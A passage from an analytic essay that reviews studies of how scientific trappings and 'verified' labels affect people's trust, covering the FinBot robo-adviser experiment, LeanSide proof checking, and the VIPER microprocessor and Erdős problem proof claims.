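The two sets of experiments differed in more than their use of text or pictures, so they don't establish that only words persuade. The article about criminals already discussed brain scans at length, so its readers may have been impressed before they saw the picture. The text experiments used only circular explanations, which left plenty of room for ratings to improve. Participants in the picture experiments were asked whether they agreed with a conclusion, while those in the text experiments were asked how satisfying they found an explanation.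 This difference may account for some of the contrast, since Bennett and McLaughlin found smaller effects on convincingness than on satisfaction.

Weisberg and colleagues describe a fairer comparison by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, in which the material and the question were the same. People were given explanations with no neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience text, or with that same text and a brain image. The text raised ratings, and the image added nothing further. The experiment didn't test an image on its own.

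A sentence can seem to supply a missing reason. Someone who reads that frontal lobe circuits cause the curse of knowledge may feel that this explains why it happens. The picture of an active frontal lobe added no reason to an article that already discussed brain scans, and neither did the bar charts in the drug experiments, which repeated two numbers from the text. Eriksson's sentence is harder to classify, because it could make the research look more thorough but could hardly seem to explain the findings.

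### Do experts see through it?

In the 2008 experiments, 81 people without special training and 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class rated bad explanations higher when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. The 48 neuroscience experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when these contained it. The students were affected even though they were taking a course in the subject, but 22 people are too few to show much about courses in general.

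Väth and colleagues tested expertise more systematically in a preregistered online study with 430 participants, whom they sorted into six levels, from people without a high school diploma to postdocs, lecturers or professors in neuroscience and related fields. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings among less expert participants, and this advantage shrank as expertise increased. The coefficients of their model imply that it disappears somewhere between a degree in natural science and a PhD in neuroscience. Above that point, the irrelevant material lowered ratings.

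This resembles the difference that Eriksson found between fields, and it has the same weakness, since researchers can't randomly assign people to become professors. Of the six levels, the lower ones measure general education and the top two measure knowledge of neuroscience, so the study also can't show whether a professor of chemistry would be as hard to impress as a professor of neuroscience.

One result suggests the opposite. The Jury Expert mentions a later experiment from Tal's lab with 111 people, in which a chart had more influence on those who claimed a stronger scientific background. The result deserves little weight because it relies on self-reported background and comes from the line of research whose main effect did not replicate. Still, respect for science is different from knowledge of a subject, and respect alone could make someone easier to impress.

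The experts in Väth and colleagues' study resisted the irrelevant neuroscience, but the study found no evidence that they were better than other people at telling a good explanation from a circular one. Some participants with years in academia gave two or three points out of a possible three to explanations that merely repeated the result. An earlier study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that experts did much better, rating good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, so the question isn't settled. But ignoring irrelevant scientific detail and judging the argument may be separate skills. If they are, an expert could dismiss a pointless equation and still fail to notice that a premise restates the conclusion.

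Experts' own opinions may also matter. In two experiments reported in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. People judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the outcome matched what they already believed, but judged the identical study harshly when it didn't. Sokal suspected something similar of the editors who published his hoax. As Weisberg and her colleagues point out, every version of the article included neuroscience, so the experiments show that people favour welcome conclusions but can't show that neuroscience increased this bias. The participants weren't selected for expertise, but nothing in the results suggests that experts would be exempt.

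None of these experiments asked mathematicians to judge a proof. The experts could recognize irrelevant neuroscience because it came from their own field. The closest evidence on mathematics still comes from Eriksson's participants with technical degrees.

### Why would an irrelevant trapping work?

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which imply different effects when a text is harder to understand or its reader knows more. The predictions in the table are inferred from these mechanisms, because few of the experiments were designed to test them against one another.

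| Proposed mechanism | Effect of making the text more obscure | Effect on experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who can't follow the content judge by appearances | Trappings help more | Small, unless they are skimming |
| Readers take obscurity for depth (the "guru effect") | The text itself gains credit, if readers trust the writer | Small, unless the text is obscure to them too |
| Readers treat formalism as a sign of effort or skill | Obscurity isn't needed, only the look of hard work | They reward work that is hard to do, but not symbols that anyone could copy |
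| Readers think they have found a cause | Plain words should work as well as jargon | Small, once they see that the cause explains nothing |
| Readers trust what they can read easily | The text loses credit | Smaller loss, because they find it easier to read |

The first account comes from research on persuasion, which distinguishes a central route, through evidence and argument, from a peripheral route, through surface cues. Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* criticizes work on brain images for neglecting these theories. On this view, whether a brain image persuades people probably depends on whether it is central to the message and whether the audience is willing and able to think the message through. This account fits well with the decline of the neuroscience effect with expertise and with the difference Eriksson found between fields.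 It fits less well with the finding that technical terms worked no better than plain references to the brain, though phrases about the frontal lobe may not be hard enough to make readers give up on the content.

In 2010 the anthropologist Dan Sperber named the guru effect, in which readers who trust a writer may conclude that a passage is profound because they can't understand it. Older research on advertising is compatible with this. Haard, Slater and Long found that people rated unproven remedies such as shark cartilage as more beneficial when the descriptions contained terms they could not understand, like "angiogenesis inhibitor". The Jury Expert presents this as evidence that sounding scientific is enough to persuade people. But to separate the effect of obscurity from the effect of sounding scientific, a researcher needs a version that sounds scientific and is easy to follow. Weisberg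 and her colleagues included one in 2015, and it did as well as the obscure version. Eriksson didn't, so we can't tell from his experiment whether readers would have given as much credit to an equation they understood.

Reading formalism as a sign of effort is the most reasonable of these habits, because a reader with five minutes can't check whether a model is any good. The benefit of padding fits this account loosely, since longer explanations look like more work, though people may like length for other reasons. The small effect of brain images also fits, because a picture beside an article about brain scans doesn't suggest extra work. The account predicts that relevant, difficult mathematics should still impress experts even if it adds nothing to the argument. The advice to add equations for machine learning reviewers rests on the same assumption. An experiment could test this by giving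 mathematically trained readers relevant formalism that adds nothing to the argument, but no study described so far has done so.

The evidence on neuroscience best fits the idea that readers think they have found a cause. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found in 2016 that people generally prefer explanations that refer to a more fundamental science, even when the reference is irrelevant, and that this holds across several disciplines. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer an explanation when it includes an empty name for the phenomenon. If readers think they have found a cause, that would explain why text persuades them more than pictures do and why jargon adds nothing. It doesn't explain Eriksson's result, because his equation had no apparent connection to the researchers' findings. Neuroscience and equations may therefore persuade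 readers for different reasons, even though the effects look alike.

Scientific trappings may also make an argument less persuasive by making it harder to read. People tend to take a feeling of ease as a sign that something is familiar and true, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why a useful diagram can boost belief while a brain scan can't. They write that the scan may be no more helpful than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are. Tal, who argued that charts persuade by looking scientific, also cited Oppenheimer and others for the view that complexity can sometimes make an argument less persuasive. The lower citation rates of biology papers full of equations are consistent with this view.

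Experts' resistance to these trappings may not extend to formal proofs, because it relied on recognizing irrelevant material. A neuroscientist can see at a glance that frontal lobe circuits don't explain the curse of knowledge. But every line may be relevant in a valid derivation from doubtful premises, so an expert looking for irrelevant material might find none.

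## Do people over-trust claims that a machine has checked?

An experiment with a "mathematically verified" product did not find that people trust something just because it is labeled as verified. Most of the evidence for over-trust comes from people who thought a label covered more than it did, and from people who looked less closely at what a machine had marked as correct.

Trusting a verified product more isn't a mistake in itself, since verification may make the product better. To find over-trust, a researcher needs cases where people think a label guarantees more than it does, or where the checker wrongly approves something.

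### An investment adviser with a proof

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting 100,000 euros and wanting to invest some of it through an online bank. About three quarters of them were given FinBot, a robo-adviser (an AI program that chooses and manages investments). One group of these read nothing about its quality. Another read that it was certified by TÜV, an inspection body known in Germany for testing cars. A third read that it was mathematically verified, with formal guarantees that it worked correctly. The remaining participants were given a certified human adviser.

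The FinBot certificate came with a caveat that it did not ensure FinBot worked correctly, and the proof came with a caveat that it did not ensure FinBot followed appropriate standards and processes. Participants then answered questions about their finances, saw a portfolio and decided how much money to give FinBot. Any money they kept would go into an account that lost value to inflation and costs.

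| | FinBot, no label | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 130 | 133 | 128 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment (euros) | 51,673 | 54,454 | 56,020 | 59,696 |
| Median investment (euros) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 | 62,500 |
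| Invested nothing | 5.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The verified label did not raise trust. The three FinBot groups did not differ significantly (p = .520), and the verified group had the lowest average. The 95% interval for the difference in trust (verified minus unlabelled), calculated from the groups' means and standard deviations, runs from −0.34 to 0.10. Any increase from the label was therefore probably no more than a tenth of a point.

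The result for investments is less clear. The mean investment rose with each level of assurance, but investments varied so much within each group that chance could easily produce a rise this large (p = .538). On average, the verified group invested about 4,300 euros more than the unlabelled group, and the overall spread of investments implies an interval from about 3,300 euros less to 12,000 euros more. The label may therefore have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

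Tausch and colleagues nevertheless see strong hints of an effect in the medians, and they suggest that seals may influence behaviour without people noticing. The medians can't support this. Participants could type any sum, and many chose round numbers such as 20,000, 50,000 or 80,000. The median is the middle answer, which in the verified group was the 67th of 133. Because there were gaps between the common answers, a few people choosing 80,000 instead of 50,000 can move the median a long way.

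A rank test makes better use of the data because it ranks all the investments and compares the groups' average positions. It showed no significant difference (p = .417). The average ranks imply that a random member of the verified group would invest more than a random member of the unlabelled group about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The verified group also had the most people who invested nothing, ten compared with seven in the unlabelled group. That difference means very little, but it shows how someone could pick a statistic from this table to support either conclusion.

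The "verified" label may have had less effect because all participants saw the same portfolio, a mix of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies, whatever preferences they had stated. The paper explains that a proof could guarantee, for instance, that every client who dislikes risk gets a low-risk portfolio, so cautious participants in the verified group had some reason to doubt that FinBot was working correctly. Across the whole sample, people who thought the portfolio was riskier tended to trust their adviser less (r = −.48). Participants also had none of their own money at stake, which Tausch and colleagues consider a general problem with the study. They plan to repeat it with incentives and a longer explanation of formal verification.

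The label did make people feel that they understood FinBot better (p < .001). The verified group scored about half a standard deviation higher than the unlabelled group on statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works." Tausch and colleagues welcome this as a clearer mental model, but the questionnaire measures only how sure people are that they understand the system. The verified group's introduction to FinBot said that a proof guaranteed the right results, but didn't explain how FinBot chose investments. The unlabelled group had less to read about FinBot, so any extra information might have had the same effect. Still, the result resembles the satisfaction readers get from irrelevant sentences about the brain, which also seem to explain something but don't.

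### What people learned from a gain or a loss

At the end of the experiment, half of the participants read that their adviser had made 10% a year over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Both groups read that the result was due to the market and the investment strategy.

Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, a far greater effect than any label had. Dependability ratings averaged 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss on the seven-point scale. These differences show that the questionnaires could detect a change in trust, so insensitive measures can't be the only reason the label showed no effect.

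Tausch and colleagues consider the reaction excessive because they think a formal proof is better evidence of an adviser's quality than returns that depend partly on the market. Whether it is better evidence depends on which quality the client cares about. A proof that FinBot respects people's stated preferences is good evidence that it will do so, but little evidence that it will make money, which is what most investors want. Five years of returns are more relevant to that goal, though they are weak evidence of skill. Participants who ignored the proof and reacted to the returns may have overreacted to luck, but they weren't wrong to treat the two as different kinds of evidence.

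The researchers also expected the verified FinBot to lose more trust than the other advisers after a loss, because it had raised higher expectations. The drop in trust varied somewhat across the four advisers (p = .038), but pairwise comparisons found no significant differences. The researchers suspect that the human adviser, who had started with the most trust, lost more trust than the others, if any adviser did. Mistrust and dependability showed no such pattern. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that a "verified" label makes people lose more trust in an adviser after a loss.

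### Seals that people value and misread

People often say they value a label, yet seeing it doesn't raise their trust. Tausch and colleagues summarize an earlier study of seals for AI systems by Wischnewski and colleagues, along with several older studies of seals for websites. They report that people in the AI study considered a seal for formal verification more important than seals for transparency or training data, but seeing a seal that guaranteed a mathematical proof did not make them trust an AI more.

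The results for websites are mixed. A 2008 study by Kim and colleagues found that seals had no effect on trust, possibly because participants didn't know what the seals meant. But a 2016 study that Kim also led found that seals on shopping sites increased trust and eased people's concerns. In 2020, Adam and colleagues proposed that seals help a site that people don't yet trust but add nothing once trust is high enough. This doesn't explain the FinBot result very well, because trust in the unlabelled FinBot averaged 3.16 out of 5, which left plenty of room for it to rise.

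Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, report a seemingly more positive result. They surveyed 200 people about password managers, programs that generate and store passwords, and 86.5% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to use one that was "mathematically correct". The survey explained this as having features "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". Only ease of use drew more agreement, at 87%. More than a third of those who valued the idea gave mathematics as a reason, and one wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie".

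The survey also included a certificate from the "Password Manager Security Group", which the researchers invented to find out whether people would approve of anything that sounded good. Of the participants, 76.5% said that it would make them more willing to use the product. This is the right baseline for the 86.5%, which is only ten points higher. Most of the pairwise differences between factors were not significant. Participants also read in the question how trustworthy the product was, so they could agree that this would be attractive without any particular faith in proofs. The survey shows that the idea appeals to people, but not how much a verified label would change what they do.

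In an earlier, smaller study, Carreira and colleagues added a green verification icon to a password manager, next to features such as the vault, the password generator and the clipboard settings, and had ten people try it. When asked which features were formally verified, six people named the generator and the storage, but three said the whole program was. One of the three said, "I saw the icon in several places." When asked what the icon meant, five of the ten mentioned formal verification, and the others gave more general answers about security, such as that the passwords were safe.

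The study had only ten participants, so it can't show how common these misreadings are, but people misread web seals in a similar way long before AI. Tausch and colleagues report that Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that an accountants' seal called WebTrust led shoppers to expect better products, although it vouched only for a shop's business practices and security. Tausch and colleagues also cite work by Kirlappos, Sasse and Harvey, and by Turow, as evidence that users commonly misinterpreted online seals and relied on them too much. Later work by Lins and colleagues suggests that people may become sceptical of seals in general when a seal raises expectations that aren't met.

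In each case, people treated a limited guarantee as if it also covered something related that nobody had checked. A reader makes the same mistake by taking a valid argument's conclusion as proved when its premises are in doubt. The comparison has limits, because a shopper may be reasonable to expect decent goods from an honest, secure shop, since good business practices and good products probably go together to some extent. Valid arguments and true premises go together much less reliably, especially if the author chose the premises to reach a particular conclusion.

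Experts may not misread labels in the same way. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, reports that one interviewee distinguished between trusting AI in general and trusting a label about a model's performance. Interviewees also worried that technical labels might overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them. A lack of interest would explain much of what happened with FinBot.

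### Students whose proofs went through Lean

We can't tell from a trust rating whether people stop checking for themselves. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found no detectable relationship between how much people said they trusted a chatbot and how much they said they verified its answers (r = .01, with an interval from −.15 to .17). Self-reports may be poor measures of both, but the result suggests that someone can trust a system and still check it. To learn how people act on a "verified" label, researchers have to observe them using one.

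In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) did this with students in an advanced linear algebra course. LeanSide lets students write a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Language models divide the proof into small claims, translate each one into Lean and try to prove it. The system then translates the Lean version back into ordinary language and shows it beside the student's words, so the student can see what it checked. A claim that Lean accepts gets a green mark, and one that fails gets an error message.

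The researchers watched 23 students work for up to 90 minutes each and then interviewed them. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. They rated their confidence in their proof from 1 to 5 before each submission and talked through the feedback afterwards.

When the system accepted a whole proof that a student was unsure of, the student's confidence did not immediately rise. One student, who had given a proof a 2, said when the system accepted it, "Oh, it says it's correct, that's surprising." The student became more confident only after comparing each translated step with its intended meaning, and after a message filled in details missing from the step the student had doubted. The researchers describe the same pattern in several other students.

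This is close to ideal behaviour. The students treated the system's approval as approval of the translation, and credited themselves only after confirming that the translation said what they meant. But the study encouraged them to do this. After each round of feedback, the researchers asked whether every translation said what the student had meant, and the program required students to confirm each one before handing in their work. The study had no comparison group without these prompts, so we can't assume that students working alone would be as careful. The researchers also describe the changes in confidence without reporting average ratings.

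The students were also willing to disagree with LeanSide. They recognized 99% of the feedback that a group of experts judged inaccurate, usually because they could see that a rejected step was right. One student dismissed a correct error message because an AI summary in a search engine began with "Yes, you can". Prompted by a later error message, the student read the rest of the search result, which showed that LeanSide had been right.

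### What the green marks hid

The students examined rejected steps more closely than accepted ones. This makes sense for someone trying to finish a proof, but an accepted step can still have been mistranslated. Sometimes a student made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched, and the system corrected it during translation without telling the student. Lean then proved a correct statement that the student had not written.

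Such mistranslations affected 18 of the 1,038 correct steps and 22 of the 117 wrong ones, so a wrong step was more than ten times as likely to be mistranslated. The overall error rate understates the risk to students, because they rely on the checker most when a step is wrong.

The students often noticed these silent corrections, and in 11 rounds of revision they used them to find their own mistakes. In three cases they failed to notice that a translation had changed their meaning, usually because the step was green, and each case led to an unproductive round of revision. The true number may be higher, because the students agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps they judged. At that rate, they would have missed about seven if they had judged all 40.

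These cases are small, but they are some of the most direct evidence that people over-trust a formal check. The students were studying the mathematics, had the original and the translation side by side, and were repeatedly asked by the researchers whether the translations said what they meant. Even so, a green mark sometimes drew their attention away from that question. The effect may be stronger for readers who see only the mark, though no one has measured it.

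Green also had two meanings in LeanSide. It marked both claims that Lean had proved and any assumption a student made, because users may assume what they like. That is a good rule for a proof checker, but it gives an unexamined premise the same colour as a proved result. One wrong step got through this way because the system misclassified it as a restatement of something already known, a category it doesn't check. Guo and colleagues did not test whether students generally understood the difference.

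### Trusting code that one can't read

LeanSide has a panel that shows the Lean code behind each step. In the interviews, the researchers gave every student a five-minute introduction to Lean and asked whether the code for one step told them anything new. Twenty of the 23 said it didn't, but that it was useful to know the code was there. "I trust the system more because I know there is code behind," said one, who added that the code had provided little extra information. Another could mostly read only the comments, which are notes in ordinary language.

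This resembles the complaint that formulas impress people who can't follow them, but Eriksson's equation had no connection with the research it accompanied, whereas the Lean code had been used to check the students' work. Knowing that the code exists is a fair reason for more trust if it does what the system's makers say. The students couldn't confirm this from the code, and they would presumably have been just as reassured by a panel of Lean that proved something else. They were also talking to researchers from the team that had built the system, which may have made them kinder about a feature they couldn't use.

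The other three students learned something from the comments. One didn't know why a verified step was true and found the explanation there. Another learned that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled zero, not for the reason the student had in mind. The third was puzzled by a warning that a verified step skipped too much reasoning, and learned that the prover had justified the step circularly, using the proof's final conclusion.

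Lean correctly verified the last two steps, but the first of these didn't support the student's own reasoning, and the second didn't independently support the conclusion. The green mark didn't show either problem. The students learned of them from the comments in the code, which the researchers had invited every student to read. One of them had received a warning but needed the comments to understand it. Another student in the study said they would never have opened the panel on their own.

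The students in this study probably had a better chance than most people of spotting such problems, because they were studying the subject, many were computer science majors, and they had written the proofs themselves. Guo and colleagues note that students with this background may also be more inclined than the general public to trust formal verification, so it isn't clear which way a broader sample would differ.

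### When the checker itself makes mistakes

Lean's kernel almost never approves an invalid proof, so LeanSide's mistakes came mainly from the language models around it. Many tools that call a claim "verified" have no kernel, so their users have more opportunities to trust a wrong answer.

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a study in which 22 people checked claims in data-driven articles with the help of an automatic tool called Auto Check. The tool's verdicts matched the researchers' in 44 of 45 cases where the claim was accurate, but in only 12 of 29 where it was misleading. Most of the other misleading claims were labeled "verified", so about a quarter of the tool's "verified" verdicts were wrong.

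The participants did only slightly better, agreeing with the researchers on 15 of the 29 verdicts about misleading claims. The similar scores don't establish that the tool misled them, since misleading claims may simply be hard for both people and machines to catch. Not everyone deferred to Auto Check. One participant stopped using it for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict, and 12 of the 22 said they gained trust when their sources agreed and lost it when they found inconsistencies.

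Stronger evidence comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared ways of helping people judge answers written by an AI. Some participants checked the answers against a PDF without automated help, while others had one of two automated tools, one of which used a language model to supply supporting information. Participants with the language model's help trusted the AI that had written the answers much more than the PDF group did, by 0.97 standard deviations. Greater accuracy can't explain this difference, because the share of correct answers was fixed at 70%. Participants who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (r = .57), although this correlation can't show that the trust caused the acceptance.

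The result shows that machine-made support for an answer can raise trust in the machine that produced the answer, even when that machine is no more reliable than before. However, the language model's support was not a formal check, and the participants did not see a "verified" label. The FinBot label gave only a general assurance about the adviser. Support for a particular answer may be more persuasive because people see it while deciding whether to believe that answer, but no study described here has directly compared it with a general assurance.

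The appearance of structured evidence may be enough to make some people over-trust a claim. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) describes LinkQ, which turns questions in ordinary language into formal queries to a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relationships between them. In a study with 14 practitioners, people, including some knowledge graph experts, tended to over-trust LinkQ's results because of its "helpful" visualizations, even when the language model was wrong. A formal query can run without errors and still answer a different question from the one the user asked, much as Lean can prove a statement that its author didn't mean.

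Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *VArify*, when they gave five graduate students a chatbot that answered questions about food and disease and showed the facts it had retrieved in tables. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into the system and told the students that answers might contain mistakes. Some still accepted an answer after checking a few rows. One checked "a couple of strings of information" and thought the answer "looked right". Another relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe".

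Lee and colleagues call this behaviour "consistent with" over-trust because they couldn't observe what the students were thinking. That caution is appropriate, since the study had only five people and no comparison group. The study still illustrates a problem that proof checkers share with tables of facts. A person who finds that several entries match the answer has confirmed that the two agree, but not that the entries are true.

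### Does a label make people relax?

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that helps researchers review scientific literature and requires a person to approve its work at several stages. After using it briefly, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The tool had no "verified" label, so this survey answer measures people's willingness to rely on the tool but not the effect of a label.

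Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a label in real use, although a person rather than a machine did the checking. First-year students in a university economics course received podcasts, questions and study guides labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". A named teaching assistant had checked everything against the course materials and had revised or regenerated anything vague or inconsistent with them. Afterwards, a research assistant collected comments from 36 students.

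One student had been half-listening for mistakes until she noticed the label. "After that, I relaxed and actually learned," she said. Another said the label made him more critical, because he stopped wondering whether the material was right and started asking deeper questions about it. Others said they trusted the assistant, whom they knew from tutorials, and not the AI. The comments come from notes made at the time, and the researchers use them only as illustrations.

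Relaxing was reasonable here because someone competent had done the checking. If the teaching assistant had stopped reading the material but the label had stayed, relaxing would have been over-trust. Dang and Nguyen warn that this could easily happen, since an AI can produce study guides much faster than a person can check them. The student would behave the same way in both cases, so to tell whether a label misleads people, researchers need to know what checking was done as well as how people respond to the label.

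A Lean check is less likely to deteriorate in this way, because it is easy to repeat and the kernel applies the same rules every time. But the check never covered the premises, so anyone who examines them less carefully because of it is making a mistake from the start.

### Which forms of over-trust have researchers found?

The best-supported form of over-trust is reading too much into a label's scope. It appears in the work on web seals and in the small password manager study, and it happens because people see an icon on part of a product and assume it covers the rest. Researchers have also observed people giving less scrutiny to whatever a machine has approved, but the clearest examples with a formal checker are a few missed mistranslations in one study of 23 students. These examples establish that this happens, but there are too few to estimate how often.

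The form of over-trust with the least support is a general rise in trust caused by the word "verified". In the FinBot experiment, any such rise was probably tiny, and the earlier study of AI seals did not find one. Both results concern products that people knew little about and had no reason to believe in. They don't rule out a larger effect on someone who wants to believe a claim and is looking for a reason to, and research on how people judge welcome conclusions gives some reason to expect one.

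Searches for user studies up to October 2026 found none that tested whether people believe a conclusion too strongly because a machine has checked the steps leading to it, which is the kind of over-trust most relevant to arguments. The LeanSide students came closest, but they were proving theorems and had no reason to doubt the premises, which their course had supplied. An experiment would need to ask readers about the premises of a disputed argument and compare approval by a proof checker with approval by a careful person. Without that comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether readers were responding to the machine or to learning that anyone had checked the argument.

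## What happened when "proved" was used as a public claim?

People have been announcing machine-checked proofs to the public since the 1980s. Nobody measured what readers of these announcements believed, so the record can't replace the missing experiment on disputed arguments. But it shows how the announcements came to overstate what a machine had checked, and how long it took for someone to point this out. It took about two years for a British microprocessor and about three hours for a mathematics problem.

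### A microprocessor sold with a proof

In the 1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems whose failure could kill people. The project's leader, Kershaw (1987), wrote in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that computers could in principle prevent many accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but were not yet reliable enough to be put in charge of human lives.

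In 1987 two designers of the VIPER microprocessor wrote that they had used mathematics to "prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". A 1988 advertisement for seminars offered "a proof that the chip conforms to it". This went further than the paper, whose claim covered only the circuit design, not the physical chip. NASA then commissioned an outside review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which concluded that nobody had completed a proof even for the design.

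The designers had described VIPER at four levels, each more detailed than the one above. The top level is a function that takes the contents of the registers and memory and returns their contents after one instruction. The major-state level splits an instruction into phases, such as fetching it or reading memory. The block level describes subsystems such as the arithmetic unit, and the gate level is the manufacturers' circuit. If someone proves that each level does what the level above requires, then the circuit carries out every instruction as specified. That conclusion doesn't follow if any of these proofs is missing.

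| Levels to connect | What was done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major-state | A proof by hand | Failed, because the major-state description was wrong |
| Top and major-state | A machine-checked proof | Complete, using a corrected description |
| Major-state and block | No machine proof attempted | No link |
| Top and block, directly | A machine-assisted analysis | Unfinished |
| Block and gate | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

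Avra Cohn of Cambridge University produced the complete proof using HOL, a proof assistant. Cohn (1988), in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, states what it establishes. Write s(n) for the contents of the registers and memory at time n, and NEXT for the top-level function. Suppose that the major-state machine is at its starting point at time n and next returns there d steps later. Then

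s(n + d) = NEXT(s(n)).

Cohn had to prove that once the machine has gone through all the phases of an instruction, it has done what is specified for that instruction at the top level. The proof had to cover each of the 24 possible routes through the phases. A procedure call, for example, takes four steps. According to Brock and Hunt, the work took six months and more than a million elementary inferences.

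It also found real mistakes. In the original major-state description, the machine checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. The designers' hand proof had missed this. The mistake did not reach the chips, because the designers had created the major-state level only to make the proofs easier.

For the same reason, Cohn's proof gave little support to the public claim. It connected the top level to the second, which nobody had connected to anything below it, and Brock and Hunt write that it plays no part in the formal argument for the hardware. Cohn subtitled the paper "The First Level" and states in the abstract that the proof covers the first two of VIPER's levels, though the title could easily mislead someone who saw it only in a list of references.

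### Where the chain broke

Cohn next tried to connect the top level directly to the block level. She used HOL to work out symbolically what the block-level design would do for every kind of instruction. She still had to prove that these results matched the top level, but she stopped because resources were limited, HOL lacked the necessary theory of bit strings, and the rest of the proof might have required intimate knowledge of the design.

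Addition is one example of what remained unproved. At the top level, VIPER adds two 32-bit words by extending them, computing a 34-bit result and cutting it back to 32 bits. At the block level, it cuts back a 33-bit result. Brock and Hunt say that the two fairly obviously give the same answer, but nobody proved it, and in other cases the match was far less clear. The design team looked through Cohn's results and found no obvious errors. Cohn warned in 1989 that people should take "a great deal of care" before describing the block model as verified.

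RSRE had tested the link between the block and gate levels with a method it called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate gives a low output whenever one of its inputs is low, so a single test with one input low and the other unspecified covers two cases. If engineers show that a set of such tests covers every possible input, the result is as conclusive as trying each input separately. The tests found errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed, but RSRE never proved that they covered every input. The method also couldn't handle the full 32-bit arithmetic unit, so the engineers tested it in 4-bit slices and relied on conventional engineering arguments for the whole.

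The engineers ran the tests on a description in one language, and Cohn worked from a hand translation of it into another. Nobody could prove that the two versions meant the same thing, because no formal theory connected the languages.

Even an unbroken chain of proofs would have guaranteed less than a buyer might expect. The top-level specification left out resets and memory timeouts, which matter for safety. It defined addition on strings of bits but not how those strings represent positive and negative numbers, so a programmer couldn't have used it to prove that VIPER adds two whole numbers correctly.

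Brock and Hunt called the claims that VIPER had been formally verified "unfounded". They accepted that RSRE had verified it in the traditional engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking, and they did not report that the chips malfunctioned. They were not entirely neutral, since they compared VIPER throughout with the FM8502, a processor Hunt had verified. But Cohn had already reached a similar conclusion about work that included her own.

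### What did people mean by "proof"?

In *The fangs of the VIPER* (Nature, 1991), MacKenzie argued that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Some of that disagreement is visible in the NASA review, because Kershaw wrote its foreword.

Kershaw conceded that the proof was incomplete in several areas concerning arithmetic, but he was still confident that the implementation was correct because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests on actual chips. He also accepted an objection by the philosopher James Fetzer and others that, strictly speaking, no one can claim a proof of any physical device, since chips can wear out and break down even if their design has been proved correct.

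Fetzer's objection would have applied to the advertisement's wording even if every link had been complete. Brock and Hunt's objection was narrower. They thought a gate-level design could be proved to meet its specification, but that RSRE hadn't done it. An engineer who accepted both objections could still have had good reasons to buy VIPER, since Kershaw's evidence was probably better than the evidence for most chips of the time. But it was the ordinary kind of evidence, and the word "proof" suggested that VIPER had a different kind.

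In August 1989, after the public claims, RSRE improved on the lower-level checks, which had been the weakest part, by repeating them on a newer version of the chip with a more automatic method. It confirmed everything except some comparators that had too many inputs, but it didn't complete Cohn's proof.

### An Erdős problem with two versions

VIPER's designers wrote their own specification, but someone who claims to have solved a well-known mathematical problem usually didn't pose it. Readers therefore also need to know whether the formal statement expresses the problem they have heard of.

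The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. No proof checker was involved. The company's researchers admitted the mistake.

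The next month, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle was reported to have solved Erdős problem 124, apparently without human help. This claim had a real Lean proof behind it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev as writing that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on a Lean discussion forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and prominent advocate of Lean, replied that before everyone went crazy, someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the Lean statement was correct. He also wanted someone to check that the problem hadn't already been solved.

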